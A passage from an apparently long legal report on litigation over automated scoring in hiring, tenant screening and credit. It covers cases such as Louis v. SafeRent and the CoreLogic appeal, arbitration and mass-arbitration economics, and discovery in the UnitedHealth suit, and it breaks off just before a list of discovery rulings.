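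But the plaintiffs must prove that the violation was wilful. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not recklessly violate the Act if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision, even if that reading turns out to be wrong. Eightfold could therefore lose the argument about what the Act covers and still owe no statutory damages for past conduct. The withdrawn guidance helps Eightfold, because it can argue that even the CFPB had given up the plaintiffs' reading. A ruling against Eightfold would still make it much harder for other vendors to argue that the law was unclear.

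The plaintiffs also rely on a California law on investigative reports, which sets minimum damages of $10,000 per person. That minimum does not apply in class actions, so the claim would be worth much more to Kistler if she sued alone.

The plaintiffs filed in a California state court, but the case is now in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In federal court they need a concrete injury, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, also an FCRA case, suggests that a missing notice with no further consequences is not enough. If the federal judge found no such injury, the case would normally go back to state court. It could still fail there, because California's appeal courts disagree about whether FCRA plaintiffs need a concrete injury in state court (Fliegel and Simons, *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, 2026).

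Eightfold filed its reply in support of dismissal in July 2026. On October 1, Mills (2026) still listed the case in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* among those testing whether AI scores fall under the Act.

The FCRA can also help people who do have evidence of an error. Equifax, one of the main US credit bureaus, has agreed to pay $100 million over a coding mistake that produced wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. The plaintiffs claimed that Equifax lacked reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a judge gave the deal preliminary approval on August 17. Equifax's status as a consumer reporting agency was not in dispute, and the dates of the mistake were known.

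### SafeRent and the tenant score

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. The property manager Metropolitan turned down her application for an apartment because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome". She ended up renting an apartment that cost $200 more a month in a high-crime area. In May 2022 she and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, filed a class action, *Louis v. SafeRent*.

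The SafeRent score runs from 200 to 800 and is meant to predict how well someone will keep to a lease. It is based on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions. It doesn't account for vouchers, even though public agencies pay landlords more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. Landlords choose the minimum score but can't change the formula, and SafeRent doesn't reveal how much each factor counts.

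In her *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), Judge Angel Kelley rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. She reasoned that the Act forbids conduct that makes housing "unavailable" because of race and doesn't limit liability to landlords. On the facts alleged, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone determined how to calculate the scores. It could also be liable under Massachusetts discrimination law for aiding a landlord's violation.

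The plaintiffs had no figures on how often SafeRent's scores led to rejections, so they used national credit data, in which 45.1% of Black, 31.5% of Hispanic and 18.3% of White consumers had subprime credit scores. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score, 54.9% of Black applicants and 81.7% of White applicants would pass, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths mark from employment cases. For Hispanic applicants the ratio would be 0.84, above that mark.

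Metropolitan objected that these figures described the general population, not the people who applied to its buildings. That is a serious weakness, particularly because the proposed race class included only voucher holders, who all have low incomes. The racial gap in their credit scores could be quite different from the national one. Kelley let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs could not get better data before discovery, but they would have needed it at trial.

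Kelley dismissed the claim under Massachusetts's consumer protection law because the law generally requires "egregious" conduct, and the plaintiffs had not alleged any. They could have avoided the statistical problem if she had read the law to treat the use of a poorly tested score as unfair in itself.

The settlement provided up to $2.275 million, with up to $1.175 million for class members and $1.1 million for lawyers' fees and costs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model. Landlords who request an ordinary score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law. SafeRent must also train its customers in the limits of its models.

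Accounts of the deal leave it unclear whether these limits apply nationwide. An article from The Verge that Cohen Milstein reposted says they do, but the firm's own summary refers to protecting voucher holders in Massachusetts. Landlords can still check a voucher holder's credit records and reject the applicant themselves. Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers still receive scores.

The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) states that the settlement is not evidence of wrongdoing or evidence that the case could have gone to trial as a class action. Judge Kelley's 2023 opinion is therefore more useful to other tenants than the settlement, though it decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

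### When the landlord sets the criteria

An older case against the same company had the opposite outcome. SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sold a tool that checked applicants' criminal records. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son Mikhail to move into an apartment, but the tool flagged a shoplifting charge and the manager refused him. The charge was later dismissed, according to Justia's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. When Arroyo asked for a copy of the report, the company rejected the papers showing that she was her son's legal conservator.

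In February 2026 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for CoreLogic. It agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any type of defendant, but found that the company had not caused the refusal, according to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026). Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling* (2026) explains that the landlord had chosen which records would count against an applicant.

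The two rulings are compatible because SafeRent chose the factors in its tenant score and their weights, while CoreLogic's customers set the criteria for the criminal check. A vendor could therefore protect itself by giving customers more settings to adjust. Each landlord would then be responsible for its own choices, and tenants would find it harder to sue as one class.

Arroyo's case also shows that a missing-document claim can fail. Her son won $1,000 in statutory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages under the FCRA after the 2023 trial (Bryant, 2023, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*), but the appeals court reversed that ruling too.

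### Massachusetts and the Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She relied partly on the consumer protection law under which Louis and Douglas's claim had failed. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The office also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for unequal effects.

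Earnest agreed to adopt written policies on its models, set up a team to oversee them, test them regularly for unfair effects and keep records of the results. It must also report to the attorney general. These terms cover future models as well as the one under investigation, whereas the SafeRent settlement mainly restricts the use of one kind of score for one group of tenants. Testing is also more useful than such a restriction to a lender that wants to keep using software.

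The settlement doesn't establish that failing to test a model is illegal. Campbell reached it without a trial, so no judge decided whether Earnest's conduct was "egregious", or whether it needed to be. Another lender could refuse to settle and make the argument that worked for SafeRent.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement supporting Louis and Douglas. But an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to start removing rules that support it. The order does not bind judges or private plaintiffs, but its practical effect on them varies by area of law.

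Housing claims are relatively secure because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its rule on how to prove such claims. Without the rule, tenants could still sue, but courts would have to work out more of how to prove them.

Credit claims are much more exposed to regulatory change. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and plaintiffs have relied heavily on the regulation that interprets the Act to cover it. The CFPB proposed reversing that regulation in November 2025. The Act also protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith, so a lender that relied on such a rule could escape liability even if a court later found the rule wrong.

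In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII. Workday and other defendants can quote the memo, but it can't repeal the 1991 amendment.

The federal government is also challenging the states. The April 2025 order asked the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, and a second order that December created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Neither order displaces a state law by itself. Congress could, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

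In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over the state's AI law. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, this was the first time the department had intervened as a plaintiff in a case over a state AI law. xAI argued, among other things, that requiring AI systems to avoid unequal effects compels speech. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and the judge suspended enforcement. Colorado soon replaced the statute with a narrower one, and the court did not rule on the challengers' arguments.

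Overriding AI statutes would not necessarily affect the laws used against Earnest, which apply equally to a lender that scores applications by hand. A ruling that the Constitution forbids states from banning unequal effects would do far more damage, because it could also invalidate older state discrimination laws.

### Public and private suits compared

*Louis* and the Earnest settlement involved similar sums, but Massachusetts law let Campbell demand documents and testimony before suing, which Louis and Douglas could not do. An attorney general can therefore investigate a model even if no rejected applicant knows it exists.

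Elections affect private suits less than government ones. The change of administration did not end the SafeRent settlement, which Kelley's court can enforce for five years after the company confirms that it has changed its practices. An agreement with an attorney general depends much more on whether the next one wants to enforce it. Private lawyers also bring far more cases. Credit-reporting and telemarketing disputes drove federal consumer protection suits to a ten-year high in 2025, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Most of these disputes may have nothing to do with automated decisions, so the rise doesn't show that private lawyers are replacing federal regulators.

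Private lawyers may also lack the resources for a case like *Louis*. Two of the three organisations representing the class were non-profits, Greater Boston Legal Services and the National Consumer Law Center. A suit that takes two and a half years and produces $1.1 million for fees and costs may not attract many commercial firms. An attorney general with a small budget may also prefer a simpler case.

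The state's clearest advantage is that private contracts don't bind it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop the EEOC from suing for money on that employee's behalf. The same reasoning helps state attorneys general. If a lender's application form contains a class waiver, rejected applicants may be unable to bring a class action as Louis did, and a public official may be the only one who can sue the lender on behalf of them all.

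## Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

Whether an arbitration clause keeps someone out of a class action depends on the clause's wording, whom that person wants to sue, and sometimes the product. For example, federal law bars lenders from requiring arbitration over home mortgages, but not over credit cards. When a clause applies, US courts usually enforce it, largely because of three Supreme Court rulings between 2011 and 2018.

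### How the Supreme Court came to enforce class waivers

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written agreement to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud. Another such ground is *unconscionability*, which in California means roughly that the stronger side imposed the contract and that its terms are harsh or one-sided. In 2005 California's highest court relied on unconscionability to create the *Discover Bank* rule, which barred a company from enforcing a class-action waiver in a take-it-or-leave-it consumer contract if disputes were likely to involve small sums and if customers accused the company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people.

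Vincent and Liza Concepcion relied on that rule when they sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down, five to four, in *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). Justice Scalia wrote that the federal Act displaced the rule, even though it also covered contracts with no arbitration clause, because class procedures take away arbitration's advantages. He reasoned that they make it slower and more formal, and put so much money at stake that an error could ruin a company with almost no right to appeal. He also thought the Concepcions already had a good remedy. AT&T paid the costs of any nonfrivolous claim, and a customer who won more than the company's last written offer would get at least $7,500 and double the lawyer's fees.

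Justice Breyer replied in dissent that AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by paying the $30.22 to anyone who complained. He wrote that no rational lawyer would take a case for a share of that, and quoted Posner's remark about lunatics and fanatics. He also argued that California treated arbitration clauses like other contracts, which was all the Act required. Breyer was right about the economics, because AT&T's terms were generous to customers who filed a claim but cost the company nothing for those who didn't. The terms therefore could not deter small overcharges, just as Medicare appeals cannot deter wrongful denials.

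*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) matters even more to people harmed by software, because it concerned the cost of experts. Merchants accused American Express of using its power over charge cards to make them accept its credit cards at fees about 30% higher than those of competing cards. Their economist estimated that proving this would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps more than $1 million. The most that one merchant could recover was $12,850, or $38,549 after tripling. The U.S. Supreme Court still enforced the class waiver, by five votes to three. Scalia wrote that antitrust law does not guarantee "an affordable procedural path" for every claim. He accepted that an arbitration clause could not forbid people from asserting a legal right, and perhaps could not impose prohibitively high filing fees, but he would not extend these limits to the cost of proof.

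Dissenting in *American Express Company v. Italian Colors Restaurant*, Kagan (2013) summed up the majority's message to the merchants as "Too darn bad." She would have let American Express ban class arbitration if the merchants could have shared the cost of an expert report some other way. But the contract also stopped them from combining their claims, and its confidentiality terms kept them from commissioning a report together. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool of age bias is in much the same position, because the statistical analysis costs about as much for one applicant as for thousands.

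In the last of the three rulings, *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), employees who wanted to sue together over unpaid wages argued that federal labour law protected group suits regardless of their contracts, because it covers workers' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Justice Gorsuch, writing for a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the phrase concerns unions and collective bargaining and gives no right to a class or collective action. Ginsburg (2018), in *Epic Systems Corporation v. Lewis*, wrote for the four dissenters that Congress had passed the law because a single employee has little power against an employer. She added that most wage claims are too small to pursue alone and that suing together reduces the risk of retaliation. Howe (2018), in *Employers prevail in arbitration case*, reports her closing warning that some employers would now find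 it worthwhile to underpay.

Both the 2013 and 2018 opinions drew on *Gilmer* (1991), in which the Court sent an age discrimination claim to arbitration even though the age discrimination law expressly allows collective actions. An employer with a suitable arbitration clause in its application form could therefore keep someone like Derek Mobley from joining a collective action against it for age discrimination.

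Congress could change all this, since the Court was interpreting statutes. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule against class waivers in many financial contracts, but Congress cancelled it within months.

### Who has signed a clause

| Who wants to sue | Are they usually bound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and credit card customers | Often | The account terms include a clause. |
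| Mortgage borrowers | No | Federal law forbids mandatory arbitration in home loans. |
| Platform workers, such as couriers | Usually, unless they opted out | They click through the terms to get work. |
| Employees | Often | The employer makes signing a condition of the job. |
| Job applicants suing a vendor | Often not | Any clause they accepted is usually with the employer. |
| Medicare Advantage members | Apparently seldom | UnitedHealth and Humana fought their cases on other grounds. |
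| Members of employers' health plans | Not for the final word on a denied claim | A federal rule preserves their right to go to court. |
| People claiming public benefits | Generally not | They rely on a statute and have no contract with the agency. |

The CFPB's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found that arbitration clauses covered just over half of outstanding credit card debt and 44% of insured bank deposits. Among cardholders whose contracts had a clause, fewer than 7% understood that they could not sue in court.

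Weisenfeld (2018), in *Supreme Court Restricts Employee Class Actions in Pro-Arbitration Ruling*, estimates that *Epic Systems* could affect 25 million employment contracts. Colvin (2018), in *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration*, puts the number of American workers under mandatory arbitration much higher, at about 60 million, because many of their agreements had no express class waiver. The 1925 Act exempts transport workers engaged in interstate commerce, but courts have disagreed about which local drivers that includes.

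Arbitration clauses cover some groups more than others, which probably explains part of the pattern of suits so far. Patients, rejected job applicants and rejected tenants brought the best-known cases over automated decisions, and many of them never signed a contract with the company they are suing. A bank that closes accounts because of a fraud score, or a delivery platform whose software cuts off couriers, may make just as many mistakes. But the people affected have usually agreed to arbitrate, so the lack of class actions against such companies is poor evidence that their software works well.

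### Vendors that rely on someone else's clause

A vendor may try to enforce an arbitration clause in a contract it never signed. The Supreme Court held in *Arthur Andersen v. Carlisle* (2009) that it can do so if state contract law allows it. This is easiest if the deployer's contract expressly covers its suppliers or agents. Otherwise, the vendor can argue *equitable estoppel*, the principle that someone who bases a claim on a contract cannot reject its inconvenient terms.

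In *Johnson v. Mitek Systems* (2022), a driver had accepted an arbitration clause when he signed up with HyreCar, a car rental platform that used Mitek's software to check his identity from his photograph and driving licence. He sued Mitek under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and Mitek asked to arbitrate under HyreCar's terms. The federal appeals court in Chicago refused because Mitek, as a supplier to HyreCar, was not among the parties the clause covered. The driver's complaint was about how Mitek handled his facial data, so the court did not decide whether Mitek could have compelled arbitration if he had disputed the software's answer. A deployer can avoid this result by adding a few words about technology suppliers to its terms.

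The agent theory in *Mobley v. Workday* could make this argument easier for vendors. If Mobley proves that Workday was the employers' agent, Workday could ask Judge Lin to remove people who accepted application terms requiring arbitration with the employer "and its agents". Even if few forms have such wording, she might have to examine hundreds of them, and Workday could cite that work as another reason not to certify a class. An applicant who sues over Workday's own conduct under California law would have a better answer, since that claim depends less on the employer.

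### How a mass arbitration works

Class waivers leave people free to file individual claims, and mass arbitration uses that freedom on a large scale. Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers many consumer and employment cases, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers advertise for clients, sign them up one at a time and check that each has an arbitration agreement with the company.
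2. If the contract requires it, each client sends the company a notice and waits, often for 30 or 60 days, while the two sides try to settle.
3. The lawyers file the claims. The AAA treats 25 or more similar ones with coordinated lawyers as a mass arbitration, and each side pays a flat fee to open it.
4. A *process arbitrator* decides whether the claims meet the filing requirements. A mediator may try to settle all of them together.
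5. If that fails, both sides pay a fee for each case, and then another to appoint the arbitrators who will decide them.
6. Each claimant gets a separate decision, after a hearing or on documents alone.

Filing fees can make mass arbitration a source of pressure on companies. In August and September 2019, lawyers for DoorDash couriers filed 6,250 claims that the company had wrongly treated the couriers as contractors instead of employees. The rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) at the time required $300 from each courier and $1,900 from DoorDash for each claim. The couriers paid more than $1.2 million. DoorDash refused to pay its share of nearly $12 million, claiming that the filings had serious defects, and the AAA closed the files.

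In February 2020, in *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ordered DoorDash to arbitrate immediately with 5,010 couriers. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront* (2020) put the filing fees alone at nearly $10 million. DoorDash had asked Alsup to wait for a class settlement in another case, although its contracts forbade class actions, and he called this "hypocrisy". He refused to order arbitration for 869 other couriers because their lawyers had not shown that these couriers had accepted the clause, and he warned that the lawyers would have to repay DoorDash's costs if they had overstated whom they represented.

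After one federal judge ordered the delivery company Postmates into thousands of arbitrations, it asked another for an emergency order to stop them, but the second judge refused, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Another California Federal Judge Denies Postmates' Attempts to Escape Thousands of Individual Arbitrations*.

Both disputes were about the couriers' employment status. No mass arbitration over an automated decision about care, work, housing, credit or benefits is publicly known, though one could have settled confidentially. The nearest example is about 50,000 claims that Samsung's photo software scanned people's faces without the consent that Illinois law requires. Those claims concerned the collection of data rather than an automated decision such as denying someone a job or a loan.

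### What 5,000 claims cost today

The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) spreads the cost over several stages. The company's fee for each case falls from $325 for the first 500 cases to $250 for the next 1,000, $175 for the next 1,500 and $100 after that. For 5,000 claims, this comes to:

500 × $325 + 1,000 × $250 + 1,500 × $175 + 2,000 × $100 = $875,000

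The table adds the later stages. It assumes that the AAA appoints the arbitrators directly, which is the cheaper method, and that each case takes an arbitrator ten hours.

| Stage | Company pays | Claimants pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the mass arbitration (credited to the next fee) | $8,125 | $3,125 |
| Fee for each case | $875,000 | $400,000 |
| Appointing arbitrators, at $450 and $50 a case | $2.25 million | $250,000 |
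| Final fee, at $600 a case | $3 million | nothing |
| Arbitrators' time, at $300 an hour | $15 million | nothing |
| **Total** | **$21.1 million** | **$650,000** |

At the rates in DoorDash's case, a company facing 5,000 claims would have owed $9.5 million up front, compared with $8,125 now. DoorDash's couriers filed under the AAA's commercial rules, so this compares two different kinds of case, but the change in approach is clear. The company can now test whether the claims are properly filed, and talk to a mediator, before the larger fees are due. If it fights every case to the end, though, it may pay more than DoorDash was asked to pay at the start.

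If each of the 5,000 claimants wants $500, the company could pay them all in full for $2.5 million, about an eighth of the cost of hearing their cases. It has nearly as much reason to settle if it did nothing wrong, because an arbitrator can generally make the claimants bear those costs only if a claim was frivolous or meant to harass. Critics judge class actions by whether firms that obey the law pay less than firms that break it, and mass arbitration therefore does badly on the same test.

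Mass arbitration can also be too weak to deter a large wrong. The hypothetical insurer in the earlier example kept $500 million by wrongly denying a million claims. If 5,000 of its customers arbitrated and all of them won, it would pay about $23.6 million in fees and awards and keep $476 million. At these rates, about 107,000 people, or nearly 11% of those it wronged, would have to file to wipe out its gain. Only 0.2% contest a denial in that example, so the lawyers would have to find more than 50 times as many people as that.

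Employment claims take longer to hear and cost more to arbitrate. Epstein Becker Green, which represents employers, estimated in 2020 that the arbitration costs of a single employee's case in California came to about $60,000, before legal fees. At that rate, even 500 claims from rejected applicants could cost an employer $30 million, although most would settle long before incurring the full cost.

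### Batches, test cases and refusals to pay

Companies have tried to reduce this pressure by rewriting their contracts. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* lists test cases, terms that make claimants pay for frivolous filings, and refusing to pay the opening fees. Other companies require extra steps before filing, such as a detailed personal notice or a telephone call with each customer. Those steps can screen out people like the 869 couriers whose lawyers could not show that their clients had agreed to arbitrate. They also raise the lawyers' costs for every client, including those with good claims.

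*Batching* means hearing a limited number of claims at a time. If a contract allows 50 at once and each batch takes six months, the last of 5,000 claimants would wait 50 years for a decision. In *MacClelland v. Cellco* (2022), a federal judge in California refused to enforce a Verizon contract that allowed only ten at a time, after calculating that resolving the claims of about 2,700 customers would take about 156 years.

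Test cases are more defensible. The two sides pick a few claims, arbitrators decide them, and both sides use the results to negotiate the remaining claims. This suits disputes over software because arbitrators could establish in a few thorough hearings what a program did and whether people reviewed its output. But it is fair only if the other claimants can see the results and still present their own cases.

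DoorDash changed arbitration providers. Its law firm, Gibson Dunn, approached the International Institute for Conflict Prevention & Resolution (CPR) in May 2019, three months before the first couriers filed claims. The two exchanged drafts of a new procedure for mass claims, and Gibson Dunn suggested changes. CPR published the procedure that November, and DoorDash began asking couriers to accept CPR in place of the AAA. Alsup refused to keep the correspondence secret because the public could use it to judge how impartial CPR was.

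The AAA changed its rules in January 2024 to introduce the staged fees. Companies' lawyers were not satisfied. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor argued that the new rules would not solve the main problems of mass arbitration unless companies also wrote their contracts carefully.

Companies that refuse to pay the fees have had mixed results in court. Samsung declined to pay about $4 million in filing fees for the face-scanning claims, and in *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024) the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a judge could not make it pay, because the contract left fee disputes to the AAA. California is stricter. Under a state law that took effect in 2020, a company that does not pay within 30 days can lose its right to arbitrate, and the worker or customer can go to court. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the state's highest court limited that penalty to companies that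 pay late wilfully, fraudulently or through gross negligence. The AAA can also refuse to handle a company's future consumer cases, which may expose the company to the class actions the clause was meant to prevent.

### *Heckman v. Live Nation*

After customers accused Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, of monopolising ticket sales, Ticketmaster relied on terms that sent every dispute to a new arbitration provider, New Era ADR. According to Perkins Coie, New Era's stated mission is to help clients with their "mass arbitration risk". In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the arbitration agreement, so the customers could pursue a class action in court.

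Ticketmaster could change its terms without notice, and the court found New Era's rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory", as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Holds Arbitration Agreement with Certain Mass Arbitration Protocols Unenforceable* (2024) reports. MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation*, a law firm's summary, sets out the main faults:

- Decisions in the test cases would govern later claims, although those claimants could not take part in the test cases or even read the decisions.
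- Claimants had little or no discovery.
- The rules for selecting arbitrators were unfair.
- The right of appeal was limited and lopsided. If an arbitrator ordered Ticketmaster to change its conduct, the company could appeal. A customer who asked for such an order and didn't get it could not.

The first two would be especially harmful in a dispute over software. If a company defeated a few badly prepared claims about its scoring model, thousands of other people could lose theirs without seeing the evidence or how the arbitrator interpreted it.

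The court's second reason could matter more in the long run. It held that the 1925 Act did not protect this procedure because it was "not arbitration as envisioned by the FAA". Scalia had used the same words in *Concepcion* to explain why states could not impose class procedures on companies. If the Act protects arbitration because it is informal and one-to-one, a company that designs a system to process thousands of claims together cannot easily rely on it. Without the Act's protection, California's *Discover Bank* rule applies again, and the class waiver fails.

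Defence lawyers read the decision narrowly. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) calls it flawed and argues that it depends on features peculiar to New Era. Later rulings partly support this reading. *Update on Heckman v. Live Nation* (Decter and Devlin, 2024) reports that within two months a district court had enforced another company's mass arbitration terms. In *Jones v. Starz* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let the provider JAMS put about 7,300 privacy claims against a streaming service before one arbitrator. The court distinguished this consolidation from a class proceeding because each customer remained a party to the case.

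Live Nation petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review in May 2025 (docket, *Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. v. Heckman*, 2025), and the Court declined to hear the case that October. Companies in the western states can therefore still group claims, but doing so is risky if the results bind people who did not take part.

### Speed, cost and who gets paid

Businesses defend individual arbitration as quicker and cheaper than court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* describes it as "fast, fair, and efficient". In *Concepcion*, Scalia cited 2007 AAA figures showing that consumer cases that reached a decision took six months on average, or four if the arbitrator used documents alone. By contrast, the AAA had opened 283 class arbitrations by September 2009, and none had produced a final award on the merits. The 162 that had ended without one took an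 average of 630 days.

Six months is a good result for someone with one dispute. Frances Walter waited more than twice as long for a judge. But the figures describe ordinary cases. When Alsup issued his order, six months after the first DoorDash couriers had filed, none of them had received a hearing.

The cost of arbitration to an individual varies. AT&T's contract required the company to pay all of it. Under the *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026) of NAM, another arbitration provider, a consumer who files alone pays $225 unless the contract or state law sets a lower amount, and the company pays at least $385. The $225 fee is 45% of a $500 claim. In an AAA mass arbitration, the same consumer would pay roughly $130, which the lawyers often advance.

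The CFPB's 2015 study has the most useful evidence on outcomes, and both sides cite it. It looked at AAA disputes over six kinds of financial product, including credit cards, payday loans and private student loans. Among cases filed in 2010 and 2011, the CFPB found 32 in which arbitrators had awarded consumers relief on their own claims. Those awards totaled $172,433, an average of almost $5,400. The CFPB also examined five years of class settlements in federal consumer finance cases. Those settlements had paid or were due to pay $1.1 billion to at least 34 million people, or about $32 each.

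The averages that defenders of arbitration emphasise, $5,400 in arbitration against $32 in class settlements, are misleading to compare because the two groups had different claims. People may well arbitrate over a $5,000 loss, but almost never over a wrongful $30 fee. The totals matter more for deterrence. Even counting about $190,000 of debt that arbitrators cancelled, companies lost roughly $180,000 a year in these decisions, against $220 million a year in class settlements. Many other arbitrations probably settled on terms that the CFPB could not see, so the true gap is smaller, but those settlements would have to total more than a thousand times the recorded awards to close it.

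The CFPB's figures all predate mass arbitration, through which many thousands of people have since brought small claims. Nobody has published comparable figures on what those people received.

### Evidence and orders in a private hearing

Mass arbitration solves part of the problem in *Italian Colors*. If 5,000 applicants have the same lawyers, a $500,000 analysis of a hiring tool costs each applicant $100. The lawyers can also compare their clients' files and may notice that a program treated the clients alike. But a confidentiality clause like American Express's could prevent them from using one client's documents in another's case, and an arbitrator hearing a single claim may see no reason to order the company to produce data on everyone else. The expert needs that data to calculate a selection rate, which depends on how many applicants passed as well as how many failed, and the lawyers'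 clients will mostly be people who failed.

Arbitrators seldom publish reasoned decisions in consumer cases, and a decision for one claimant usually doesn't bind the company in the next case. One arbitrator could find that an insurer's physicians merely signed what software recommended, and another could hear the same witnesses and find the opposite. Neither finding would help later patients or warn other insurers. By contrast, any tenant's lawyer can read and cite Judge Kelley's opinion in the SafeRent case.

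Consumer arbitration is only partly private. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on consumer cases, including the company's name, the result and the amount of any award. Researchers can use this data to count how often a bank loses, but they can't tell from it whether a case involved a scoring model.

Arbitrators can also order a company to change how it treats the claimant, but an order for one customer may leave the software unchanged for everyone else. The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), however, that a company cannot use an arbitration clause to take away a customer's right to seek an order protecting the general public, for example under the Unfair Competition Law. A borrower with a class waiver in her contract could still ask for an order that her lender stop misdescribing how it decides applications. She would not need a certified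 class, but could not recover money for anyone else.

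## What plaintiffs can learn about a system through discovery

Plaintiffs who keep their claims in court may get evidence that an arbitrator hearing one small claim might never order a company to produce. In the suit against UnitedHealth, a judge made the company hand over documents about its software and the names of people who built and used it, but not the code or the data behind it. Job applicants suing Workday have had more trouble getting evidence because the data they most need belongs to Workday's customers.

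### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26, the material a side demands must be relevant, not privileged, and *proportional* to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The side asking must first show that the material is relevant. The other side then has to show that it isn't, or that producing it would be too burdensome. In its 2026 order, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota added that the material need not be admissible at trial, but that plaintiffs may not go on "fishing expeditions".

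The test partly favours people suing over software, because the company has nearly all the information and far more money. But relevance depends on the claim. A tenant who alleges that a score is unfair to Black applicants needs to know how scores differ between racial groups. A patient who alleges that her insurer broke a promise of physician review mainly needs to know what the physicians did. A judge could therefore order a company to give the tenant data that another judge would refuse the patient.

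Requests about software usually seek four kinds of material:

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the model, such as design papers, emails and training slides | What the company wanted from the software and how it told staff to use it | Whether the software and the staff did as planned |
| Code | Fixed rules, and which facts the program considers | How much each fact counts, if the program learned that from data |
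| Data from which the company built the model | Gaps and biases in the examples the model learned from | What the finished model does with a new person |
| Outputs, meaning each person's score or forecast | How results differ between groups, and how closely decisions followed them | Why the model produced them |

For many claims, the system's outputs are the most valuable evidence, as long as the plaintiffs can match them with what happened to each person. A company can also produce the outputs without revealing how its program works.

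### The UnitedHealth order

The patients suing UnitedHealth sent their first discovery requests in May 2025. UnitedHealth handed over the named plaintiffs' records and then asked to split discovery into stages, starting with those patients' cases. It argued that Judge Tunheim had meant to narrow the case when he let only the contract claims proceed.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed. She reasoned that Tunheim had decided which claims federal law displaced but had not limited the case to the named plaintiffs. The surviving claims could cover a breach of any term in the evidence of coverage. The patients also rely on a promise to give accurate written reasons for each denial. Elkins considered the facts and legal issues too "enmeshed" to separate, and cited *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that deciding whether to certify a class often overlaps with the merits.

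By late January 2026 the patients were back in court. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they complained that until that week UnitedHealth had produced only what it had offered for its rejected first stage. On March 9, Elkins ruled on seven categories of material and gave the company 21 days to comply:

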